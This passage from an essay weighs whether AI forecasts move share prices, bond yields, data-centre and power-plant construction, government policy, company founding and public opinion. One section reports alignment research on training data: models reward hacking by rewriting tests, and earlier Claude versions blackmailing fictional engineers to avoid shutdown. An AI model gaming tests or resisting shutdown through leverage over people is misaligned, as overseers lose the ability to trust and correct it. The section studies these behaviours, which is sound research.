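Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, told Bloomberg that he "wouldn't have made it free" if he had expected the essay to move shares, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*. He thought the essay had given investors who were already worried something to focus on. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". A Financial Times comment quoted in Fortune (2026) was more sceptical, and described an expensive market in which investors wanted an excuse to sell. If that is right, the essay influenced when investors sold more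 than whether they did.

Shares recovered somewhat on Tuesday, and IBM regained 2.7%. Reuters' *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (2026) again attributed the move to Anthropic, which had announced partnerships with software companies that investors had expected it to put out of business. American Express and Mastercard, among the shares hardest hit after the essay, were still falling that morning, according to ThinkAdvisor's *S&P 500 Rebounds as Anthropic Update Tempers AI Angst* (2026). The essay had described AI agents routing payments around card fees, so it may have affected these shares for longer.

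The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal that week, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It cites current data showing that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that the share of people using AI daily for work was stable, and adds that new technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. It also argues that replacing office workers would take far more compute than companies now use, and that the price of compute would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. Finally, because somebody has to buy what the economy produces, output can grow while households spend less only if investment, government spending or net exports rise. The paper concludes that a long slump would require AI to replace nearly all labour while governments did nothing and investors found few uses for their profits.

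Lichtenberg reports a partial defence of Citrini, based on Britain's early industrial revolution. Wages stagnated for decades while output per person grew, so workers can do badly for a long time without an economic collapse. This dispute is about whether the scenario is likely. The essay could have moved share prices even if Citadel Securities is right on every point.

Even then, the essay would show only that a scenario can make investors sell some shares. It gave nobody a reason to build a data centre. It could have helped to fulfil one of its own predictions if lenders who read it charged software companies more for loans, making them more likely to default. Shares in Blue Owl Capital, which lends to such companies, fell 3.4% that Monday, but they had already lost more than a quarter of their value since the start of the year.

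### An event study of the same days

An event study compares a share's return around an event with the return expected from its past behaviour. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) applied this method to Anthropic's COBOL announcement, using 31 companies. The study period, three trading days centred on 24 February, also included the Monday after the essay. Eight companies that maintain or modernise old computer systems lost an average of 6.4% relative to a control group of seven large software and cloud companies. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that depend on such systems lost 2.6%.

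The losses at the banks and insurers are hard to explain by COBOL alone. Gong reasoned that cheaper modernisation would hurt the companies that sell it but could help those that pay for it. Citrini's essay might explain part of the losses, because it described threats to card fees and mortgages, and Gong's sample includes American Express and Capital One. The study cannot separate the two possible causes, and Gong presents the results as exploratory.

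A better test would compare companies named in the essay with similar companies that it did not name, excluding any that Anthropic's announcements affected. Timing the price movements precisely would not help much, because the essay and the higher tariff both appeared over a weekend and American share prices first reacted to both when the market opened on Monday.

### Bond yields around model releases

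*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) averages over many events to limit the effect of other news. The July 2026 version examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the annual return from holding it until it is repaid, and falls when investors pay more for the bond. For comparison, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

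Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, random dates would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time in a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after. In a window twice as long, they would do so 13% of the time, which makes the result much less convincing.

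To separate releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median Metaculus date for "general artificial intelligence" moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17, and larger shifts towards an earlier date tended to come with larger falls in long-term yields. The S&P 500 and the shares of the chip maker Nvidia showed no clear pattern in either group. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared companies whose shares usually move with AI use to companies whose shares do not, and its results suggest that the former are more sensitive to AI developments. Releases may therefore move money between companies without moving the market as a whole.

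The fall in yields is surprising. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so news of faster growth should push yields up. A greater fear of extinction should also push them up, since there is no point in saving for a future you won't see. In a simple model, falling yields therefore mean that investors expect consumption to grow more slowly, or that they think an extreme outcome has become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall through slower growth, the average release would have to lower expected annual growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points, or nearly 1.5 points over all 30 releases. They consider this effect surprisingly large and discuss several other explanations. For example, if the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income, those people may buy more bonds, which would lower yields.

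Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that the fall in yields is good news about growth:

1. Future budget surpluses back government debt.
2. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises a good deal and government spending rises only a little.
3. News of faster growth therefore makes the debt safer.
4. Investors accept a lower yield on safer debt.

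Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that 0.1 percentage points of extra annual growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets took full account of it. In an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's data, with 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over 15 days. By that estimate, investors would need to expect only about 0.013 points of extra annual growth to produce the fall, which is far easier to believe than the simple model's result. Andrews and Farboodi reply that if American debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have changed. They find no strong pattern in that price, but leave the question open.

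A model release is a product that people can test, not a forecast, so bond traders and Metaculus volunteers can each react to it independently. The study is good evidence that investors take AI progress seriously, but it does not show that published forecasts influence them. The effect on construction would be small in any case, because a company that borrows $10 billion at a rate 0.1 percentage points lower saves $10 million a year.

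### Company spending and revenue

Citadel Securities estimated capital spending on AI in 2026 at $650 billion, about 2% of American GDP, and counted about 2,800 planned data centres in the United States. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta account for most of this spending. If forecasts of AI progress drive a large part of it, they matter far more than the Citrini essay did.

Some executives refer to such forecasts. In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told investors that people's estimates of when superintelligence would arrive ranged from a few years to seven years or more. He concluded that Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic case. If superintelligence came later, he said, Meta could use the extra compute in its existing business. Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of spending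 too little was much greater than the risk of spending too much. His argument doesn't depend on a date for AGI, and it resembles the reasoning of the engineers van Lente interviewed.

Zuckerberg's statement directly links AI timelines to construction, which supports the critics' case. But he was defending a large budget to shareholders, and might have wanted the same budget for advertising and recommendations alone. Meta's shares fell by about 11% the next day, so evidently not every investor found the forecasts convincing, although the company had also reported a large tax charge.

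The main rival explanation is that companies build data centres because customers are paying for AI. In January 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, published figures that support it:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion |
| Compute, by electrical power | 0.2 gigawatts | 0.6 gigawatts | about 1.9 gigawatts |

Revenue and computing capacity both grew about tenfold, while revenue per gigawatt stayed close to $10 billion. Friar argued that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. Companies without enough chips to meet customer demand would keep building even if nobody had published a scaling law or a forecast date for AGI.

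Revenue is a weaker explanation for the largest commitments. In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, nearly nine times its annualised revenue at the time. No company signs such contracts on the basis of present sales, so OpenAI must have relied on a forecast. Altman gave one when he said he expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. A very useful product could fulfil that sales forecast even if it fell well short of AGI. Altman's claim that spending on compute brings predictable improvement makes the forecast more believable, but improvement alone doesn't guarantee customers.

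Contracts based on OpenAI's expectations then appear as demand in other companies' accounts. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that customers had signed contracts for $625 billion of future business, about 45% of it from OpenAI. A Microsoft executive can truthfully say that contracts justify new data centres, but OpenAI can honour its share only if its own forecast is roughly right. Revenue and forecasts are therefore harder to separate than either explanation suggests.

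Apple's executives could read the same forecasts as everyone else, but the company's capital spending was only about $13 billion in its 2025 financial year. Unlike Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Apple does not rent computing to other companies, so this rough comparison favours the explanation based on customer demand. Meta did not have a large computing rental business either, yet its capital spending was about $70 billion in 2025. That is harder to explain by sales of AI, though Meta also uses AI to choose the advertisements and posts that people see.

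Economists can also use companies' spending to work out what they expect. Andrews and Farboodi report that Wachter and Wachter (2026) combined technology companies' investment with industry forecasts and inferred that these companies expect high but very uncertain economic growth. The result shows that the companies are optimistic, but it cannot show where their optimism came from.

Aschenbrenner's investment fund is the clearest case of a published AI forecast attracting money to its author. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund, named Situational Awareness after his essays, managed more than $1.5 billion and had returned 47% in the first half of the year. Its backers included Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who were investing in AI before the essays appeared and might have bought similar shares without him. The sum is less than 0.3% of the $650 billion. When a fund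 buys existing shares, the money goes to the sellers rather than into construction, although a higher share price makes it easier for a company to raise money to build later.

### Electricity forecasts and power stations

Power stations take years to build, so power companies have to plan them before the demand arrives. Regulators therefore require the companies to forecast demand and to justify new power stations by the forecast. A forecast of data centres' electricity use is also an AI forecast, although it does not predict when AGI will arrive. In December 2024 the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres had used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. A planner who expects 12% will want many more power stations than one who expects 6.7%.

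PJM, which runs the electricity grid for all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year. PJM's forecast of demand determines how much capacity it tries to buy, so a higher forecast raises the price. The July 2024 auction cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion in the previous auction. Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, repeated the calculation without data centres and found that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost.

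Unlike the Citrini case, the recalculation provides a measured response and a comparison with everything else held the same. It includes both existing data centres and those PJM expected, so the forecast alone was responsible for only part of the $9.3 billion. Existing power stations receive the higher price as well as new ones, so the recalculation is clearer evidence that a forecast moved money than that it led to construction.

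The case of Georgia comes closer to showing that forecasts affect construction. In December 2025, the state's regulators let its main power company add about 10 gigawatts of capacity, mostly to supply the data centres it expected. The regulators' own staff had warned that much of this demand might never appear. Once the plants exist, they can supply any data centre built there, so building them makes it easier for the forecast to come true. If the data centres are not built, other customers may have to pay for the plants. A regulated power company normally earns a return on what it builds, which gives it a reason to prefer high forecasts.

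A rule change in Ohio showed how unreliable such forecasts can be. Developers had asked the power company AEP Ohio for more than 30 gigawatts for new data centres. In July 2025 regulators approved terms that require large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, whether or not they use it. Requests then fell to about 13 gigawatts. A developer choosing between several sites can request power at each one, so planners who add up the requests will count the same data centre several times.

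### Internet traffic in the 1990s

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came largely from people at UUNET, an internet provider owned by the telephone company WorldCom, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in a 1998 report. Traffic had briefly grown at close to that rate in 1995 and 1996, but in 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that it was only doubling each year.

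Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and almost 2,000-fold in three years. If it doubles every year, it grows eightfold in three years. A company that built for the first rate and got the second would have about 250 times the capacity it needed after three years.

Belief in the forecast encouraged companies to spend heavily on fibre-optic cable, but it could not make people use the internet 250 times as much. The research company TeleGeography estimated in 2002 that less than 3% of the installed fibre was in use. WorldCom went bankrupt that July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

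The false statistic was one of several causes. The United States opened its telephone markets to more competition in 1996, and investors were eager to lend. Engineers also learned to send many more signals down each fibre, so companies needed fewer fibres. Digging a trench costs far more than putting extra fibre in it, so a sensible company would have left some fibre unused anyway. No comparison case shows how much each cause mattered.

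An important difference from the AI boom is that outsiders could not easily check how fast traffic was growing, because the companies kept their figures private. Anyone can measure what a new AI model does, and AI companies' sales have grown quickly. But outsiders still cannot see how much of the demand for data centres consists of overlapping requests, or how much depends on one customer's plans. A similar mistake about demand would also leave less behind, because unused fibre was still there when online video arrived years later, whereas AI chips may be out of date within a few years.

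### The sell-off of November and December 2026

Optimistic forecasts did not stop investors from selling AI shares in the autumn of 2026. The AI Futures Project's November update predicted superhuman AI researchers in 2027. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, according to Xinhua.

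The sell-off is strong evidence against the idea that promises of AGI can hold up share prices whatever else happens. Investors were worried about the Democrats' midterm victory, how companies would finance their spending, and whether that spending would be profitable. Someone can believe a forecast of superhuman AI and still have all of these worries. The forecast might add to them, since the AI Futures Project uses it to argue for a pause, which would be very bad for a company that had just ordered $100 billion of chips.

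Citrini's memo put the market's peak in October 2026, and so far that month is correct. But in November investors reported worrying about finance and politics, whereas the crash in the memo follows from mass layoffs. The actual fall was also small compared with the memo's crash. On 4 December the Nasdaq was still about 7% above its close on 23 February, the day of the Citrini panic.

Construction changes much more slowly than share prices, which can fall in an afternoon. Contractors will finish many of the data centres ordered before the sell-off, and the largest technology companies can pay for much of their construction from profits without issuing shares. Companies that rely on borrowing or new investors are more exposed. The big technology companies usually announce their annual spending plans with their results in late January and early February, so their announcements in early 2027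 will give the first good indication of whether the loss of confidence has affected construction.

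## Do forecasts move governments, laboratories and the public?

A forecast that influenced a law or the founding of a company could matter more than the Citrini essay did, because laws and companies may last for decades, while investors can reverse a decision in an afternoon. Suppose a minister reads that AGI could arrive by 2030 and quotes the date when she announces a safety institute. The forecast changed a decision only if it persuaded her to set up the institute, not if she had already planned it. It changed the outcome only if the institute then affects how AI develops. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that a forecast was read, that it was cited, that it changed a decision and that it changed an outcome. These steps need not happen in order, since people can act on a forecast they never mention.

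### Guterres and the extinction statement

The extinction statement of May 2023 is a one-sentence call for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no date or probability, so it is a warning rather than a forecast in the strict sense. Massoud (2023), in *UN chief warns AI threat on par with nuclear war*, reported Guterres's response on 12 June.

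*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, the transcript of the briefing, shows that Guterres called it to present proposals on online disinformation. He cited the statement's warning and said "we must take those warnings seriously", but added that generative AI must not distract people from the harm digital technology was already doing. When a reporter mentioned the statement and asked what the UN would do, he said he would create an advisory body on AI. He also favoured an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, though only member states could create one. Fisher and Severini say that he framed his proposals for governing AI as a direct response to the statement, which is a stronger claim than the transcript supports.

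Guterres had first proposed the advisory body in 2020, so the statement did not give him the idea. The statement may have hastened the launch, which he announced that October in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, but AI products could also explain the timing. In July he had told the Security Council that generative AI had "shocked and impressed" him (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The body's work led to a UN scientific panel on AI in 2025, but not to an agency with power over developers.

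### Vance and *AI 2027*

US Vice President JD Vance is the most senior politician known to have read *AI 2027*. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat, who had just interviewed Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and worried that China would carry on and that Americans would end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

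Vance's answer mentioned rivalry with China, as the scenario had, but left out its warning about the dangers of racing. American officials had worried about China for years, so it would be wrong to blame the scenario for this. Vance was also willing to discuss a pause, but Douthat had raised the subject, so this does not show that the scenario had changed his mind. Two months later the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, which promised less regulation.

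The administration has since become more cautious. Axios wrote in 2026 that it "just came around to the idea of AI safety", but by then officials had seen more than a year of new models. Vance's later unease was instead about some uses of AI and about people treating it as a person, as Axios reported in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026).

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. Its first recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The recommendation defines AGI as AI at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains", but gives no date for reaching it and cites no forecast.

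Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published five months earlier, had also compared a future government AGI project to the Manhattan Project. One commenter on *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* thought Ivanka Trump's sharing of the essays online might matter more. The essays had politically connected readers, but the comparison was already common, and the timing doesn't show that any commissioner took it from Aschenbrenner. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the commission's evidence "threadbare". If he is right, the commissioners wanted a race even without a careful forecast to justify it.

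A guest on *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, argues that *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* help to create the race they describe. To establish this, someone would need to find an official who changed a budget or a rule after reading these forecasts. President Trump did compare his Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to use AI in scientific research, not to build AGI.

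### Compute thresholds

President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had used that much, so the rule was about future systems. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks. If the compute used to train leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, it takes about 18 months to rise from the European threshold to the American one.

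Neither law cites a dated forecast. The AI Act justifies its threshold on the grounds that compute is one way to approximate a model's capabilities, an idea closer to the scaling laws than to any timeline. Forecasts appear more directly in expert advice. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, named "forecasts of future AI progress" among the reasons for more oversight. It suggested a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify models that might be dangerous, but warned that its definition was too imprecise for law.

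The thresholds changed what developers had to do. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the European duties began to apply that August, and California adopted the 10²⁶ figure in its own law the following month. The thresholds are good evidence that expectations about larger models influenced regulation, but weak evidence that any particular forecast did.

### Burnham's warning

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree to keep humans in control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). ABC News reported that he feared development could outpace human control (*UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

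This warning came from a letter by the government's AI Security Institute, dated the day before. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the institute wrote that it knew of no method to ensure that a model always acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. The letter also described how far companies already use AI in their research. For example, OpenAI had valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

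These findings describe the present. Burnham drew a prediction from them but gave no date, saying only that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He had other reasons for concern. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on a British ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

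The letter cannot have started Burnham's plan for an international agreement, because *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) had already described the plan on 22 September. Whether the warning changes anything will depend on the negotiations, which Britain will lead during its G20 presidency in 2027.

### The founding of AI companies

The best evidence that warnings changed a major decision comes from the companies. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

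Altman was recalling events from years before, but other evidence supports him. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had helped establish, and Thiel invested in the company. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May he emailed Elon Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI in December.

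The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit. Altman wrote it privately, before there was a company to promote, which makes it much better evidence than his tweet. It fits Fisher and Severini's argument closely, because his belief that AGI was inevitable gave him a reason to compete. He had other motives, including scientific interest and distrust of Google, and the email does not show how much each motive contributed.

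Yudkowsky influenced people mostly through arguments about danger, not predicted dates. Shane Legg is a clearer example of someone responding to a forecast. He has said he arrived at his own predicted date of 2028 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which extrapolated the growth of computing power, and he later co-founded DeepMind.

OpenAI probably made powerful AI arrive sooner. It scaled up language models earlier than its rivals did, and the success of ChatGPT in 2022 made Google hurry. But Google researchers had invented the transformer in 2017, so without OpenAI somebody else would very likely have built similar models later, though nobody can say how much later.

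### Survey experiments on the public

Researchers can measure the influence of forecasts on the public more directly by showing different forecasts to randomly chosen groups. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did this with about 2,400 American adults in March 2024. The forecasts said that transformative AI would arrive by dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing work to automation, but had no clear effect on support for policies such as retraining or a basic income.

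With 600 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference in support for a policy is nearly six percentage points, so the experiment could miss a modest effect. Participants also read the forecast only once, in a survey, whereas voters may hear similar claims for years from politicians they trust. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that publishing an early date is enough to create demand for new laws.

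Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as Belsunces Gonçalves argues. In three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. The headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. This is strong evidence against the argument for ordinary readers, but politicians and funders have limited time and money and may respond differently.

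### AI models that learn from text about AI

Forecasts and stories about dangerous AI also become training data. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, before developers teach them to be helpful and solve problems in post-training. If the pretraining text mostly portrays AI as treacherous, a model may learn to expect treachery from an AI assistant and then behave that way. Such forecasts could therefore help bring about the behaviour they predict, even if they persuade no one.

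*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether training a model on descriptions of an AI's behaviour changes how the model behaves. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the user wanted, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. The researchers trained models on invented documents that described Anthropic's AI, Claude, either as a frequent reward hacker or as one that never does it, without including any demonstrations. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking went from 4.7% to 9.1% with the "frequent" documents, or to 3.5% with the "never" documents. In another model, it went from 4.1% to 7.2% or 2.9%, respectively. Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as overwriting tests, although some small effects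 remained.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) controlled what models read from the start. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and gave each thousands of questions with two options, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to the developers or to itself.

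| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Web text plus 1% invented documents about misaligned AI | 51% |
| Web text plus 1% invented documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

The second row matters most for forecasters because it concerns human-written text. The third row is less alarming than it looks, because a model choosing at random would score 50%, and the extra negative text made no difference on questions without matching documents. After post-training, the model trained on the extra negative text was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. The good examples had a more lasting effect. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on them chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

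Two-option questions are very different from real work, and these models were far weaker than commercial ones. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported testing the same documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. After training in reasoning, the copies differed in the expected direction on Tice and colleagues' questions, but by less. In tests where the model acted as an agent, they did not differ significantly on average. In conversations, the copies trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the third, perhaps because any documents on the subject made it more salient.

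Anthropic found a larger effect in a situation its safety training didn't cover. Earlier versions of Claude had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, the company attributed this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research behind that article, puts more of the blame on gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. The researchers think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from fiction. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But in related tests, training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour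 from 22% to about 1%.

Changing what a model says it believes may not be enough to change its behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used invented documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being well aligned, in the hope that learning to cheat would then not make it misaligned in other ways. The model defended the belief even in debate, but the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. Prompts used during training that presented the cheating as acceptable did reduce it.

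*Consider keeping your threat models private* uses Hu and colleagues' results to argue that publishing a description of how AI might go wrong could make that outcome more likely. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that post-training matters more than web text, and that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean". The point about one more scenario is convincing, because Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of invented text, equivalent to roughly 100,000 copies of a 40,000-word scenario. Post-training matters more than web text only where it is thorough, as the blackmail results show.

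Secrecy would also be a poor remedy. Developers can filter their training data without asking anyone to stop writing, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples worked much better than filtering. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, and writing them requires describing the danger.

### Faster or slower development

| Case | Strongest effect supported by evidence | Direction |
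|---|---|---|
| Guterres, 2023 | Cited the extinction statement | Towards restraint |
| Vance, 2025 | Read *AI 2027* | None shown |
| US-China Commission, 2024 | No link to a particular forecast | Towards speed |
| Compute thresholds | Expectations about scaling changed legal duties | Mild restraint |
| Burnham, 2026 | Cited the institute's letter | Towards restraint |
| Founding of OpenAI | Warnings changed a decision and probably the outcome | Mostly speed |
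| Survey participants | Slightly more anxiety | None shown |
| Text in training data | Changed models' behaviour in experiments | Better or worse behaviour, not speed |

OpenAI is the hardest case to classify, because its founders also wanted to make AI safer. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI from human judgements. Developers later used it to make chatbots less harmful, but it also made them far more useful, which helped start the commercial race.

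Governments may be able to delay AGI more easily than investors can hasten it, but the largest known effect of warnings that called for restraint has so far been to encourage people to build AI. A few founders with a billionaire's support could start a laboratory within months, while Guterres needed the agreement of member states and Burnham needs the G20's. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so companies face no new legal limits yet even in Britain.

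## Plausibility and anticipatory governance as alternatives to probabilities

Many scholars who distrust AI forecasts still want governments to prepare for AI. They recommend describing several plausible futures, without assigning them probabilities, and asking what people could do in each. Think tanks and governments now produce such scenarios for AI. Ministers who read them still have to decide which dangers are worth spending money to prevent.

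### Four words for the future

A future is possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is plausible if it could come about by a credible route, and *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) calls such a future "occurrable". A probable future is likely to happen. A preferable future is one that somebody wants, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which future is preferable.

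Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study that shows how a future can be plausible yet improbable. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Such an acceleration is plausible because AI already helps with AI research, but the median AI forecasting expert gave it only a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. By contrast, it is possible but hardly plausible that every country will scrap its computers by 2030.

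### Anticipatory governance

Scenarios are one part of a broader programme called anticipatory governance, which *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) divides into foresight, engagement and integration. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defines it as society's capacity to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". The timing matters because of a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. As Selin (2011) explains it, nobody can predict a technology's effects until people adopt it, but by then markets and institutions have grown around it and made it hard to change.

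Guston's centre at Arizona State University tried all three parts of anticipatory governance on nanotechnology. For foresight, it wrote short scenes about future products, asked scientists to remove technical errors, and distributed the scenes for discussion. It also ran scenario workshops with laboratories. One laboratory was developing a table-top device to detect disease before symptoms appear, and its researchers changed their focus after the workshop.

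Engagement means letting the public deliberate while a technology is still taking shape. In 2008 the centre organised a forum at six places across the United States, where ordinary citizens discussed using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Integration means having social scientists work alongside engineers. The centre trained ten doctoral students to carry out twenty laboratory studies, in which they encouraged researchers to think about the social side of their decisions. Guston reports that some laboratories changed their practices. He argues that the three parts depend on one another, since citizens need futures to discuss and the social scientists need to know what citizens value.

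The centre reported these results itself, and a change in one laboratory is much smaller than a change in an industry. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) discusses critics who say that the public knew almost nothing about nanotechnology and that scholars who work closely with scientists become complicit in their hubris. The first complaint is weaker for AI, because hundreds of millions of people use it every week. The second may be stronger, because a social scientist inside an AI company would depend on the company for access.

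### The case for leaving probabilities out

Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because probabilities must add up to 100% over a complete list of outcomes, and nobody can list everything that might happen in 30 years. A planner can add an "other" category but cannot prepare for it. The UK government gives a related reason for using scenarios: collecting data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown.

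Others want to keep probabilities. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009) sets out the argument that planners can attach probabilities to scenarios if the probabilities openly express assumptions, imagination and expert judgement, and do more than extend a trend. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) defends a place for plausibility but argues that the field has wasted effort choosing between plausibility and probability. It proposes a wider set of methods that combine both.

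The case for plausibility assumes that the word "plausible" makes people think more broadly than "probable" does. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami et al., 2025) tested this during the coronavirus pandemic. Participants considered either further waves of the virus in Britain or the British housing market, and gave extreme high and low values for outcomes such as the number of deaths. One group had to give "probable" values, another "plausible" ones and a third "surprising" ones. The first two groups gave similar values, while the third gave more extreme ones. Extreme values are not necessarily better, but the result suggests that planners who want people to imagine more than they already expect should ask for surprises.

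### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025), published for the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios. Özcan and colleagues used morphological analysis, in which planners list the main uncertainties, give each a few possible values, and discard inconsistent combinations.

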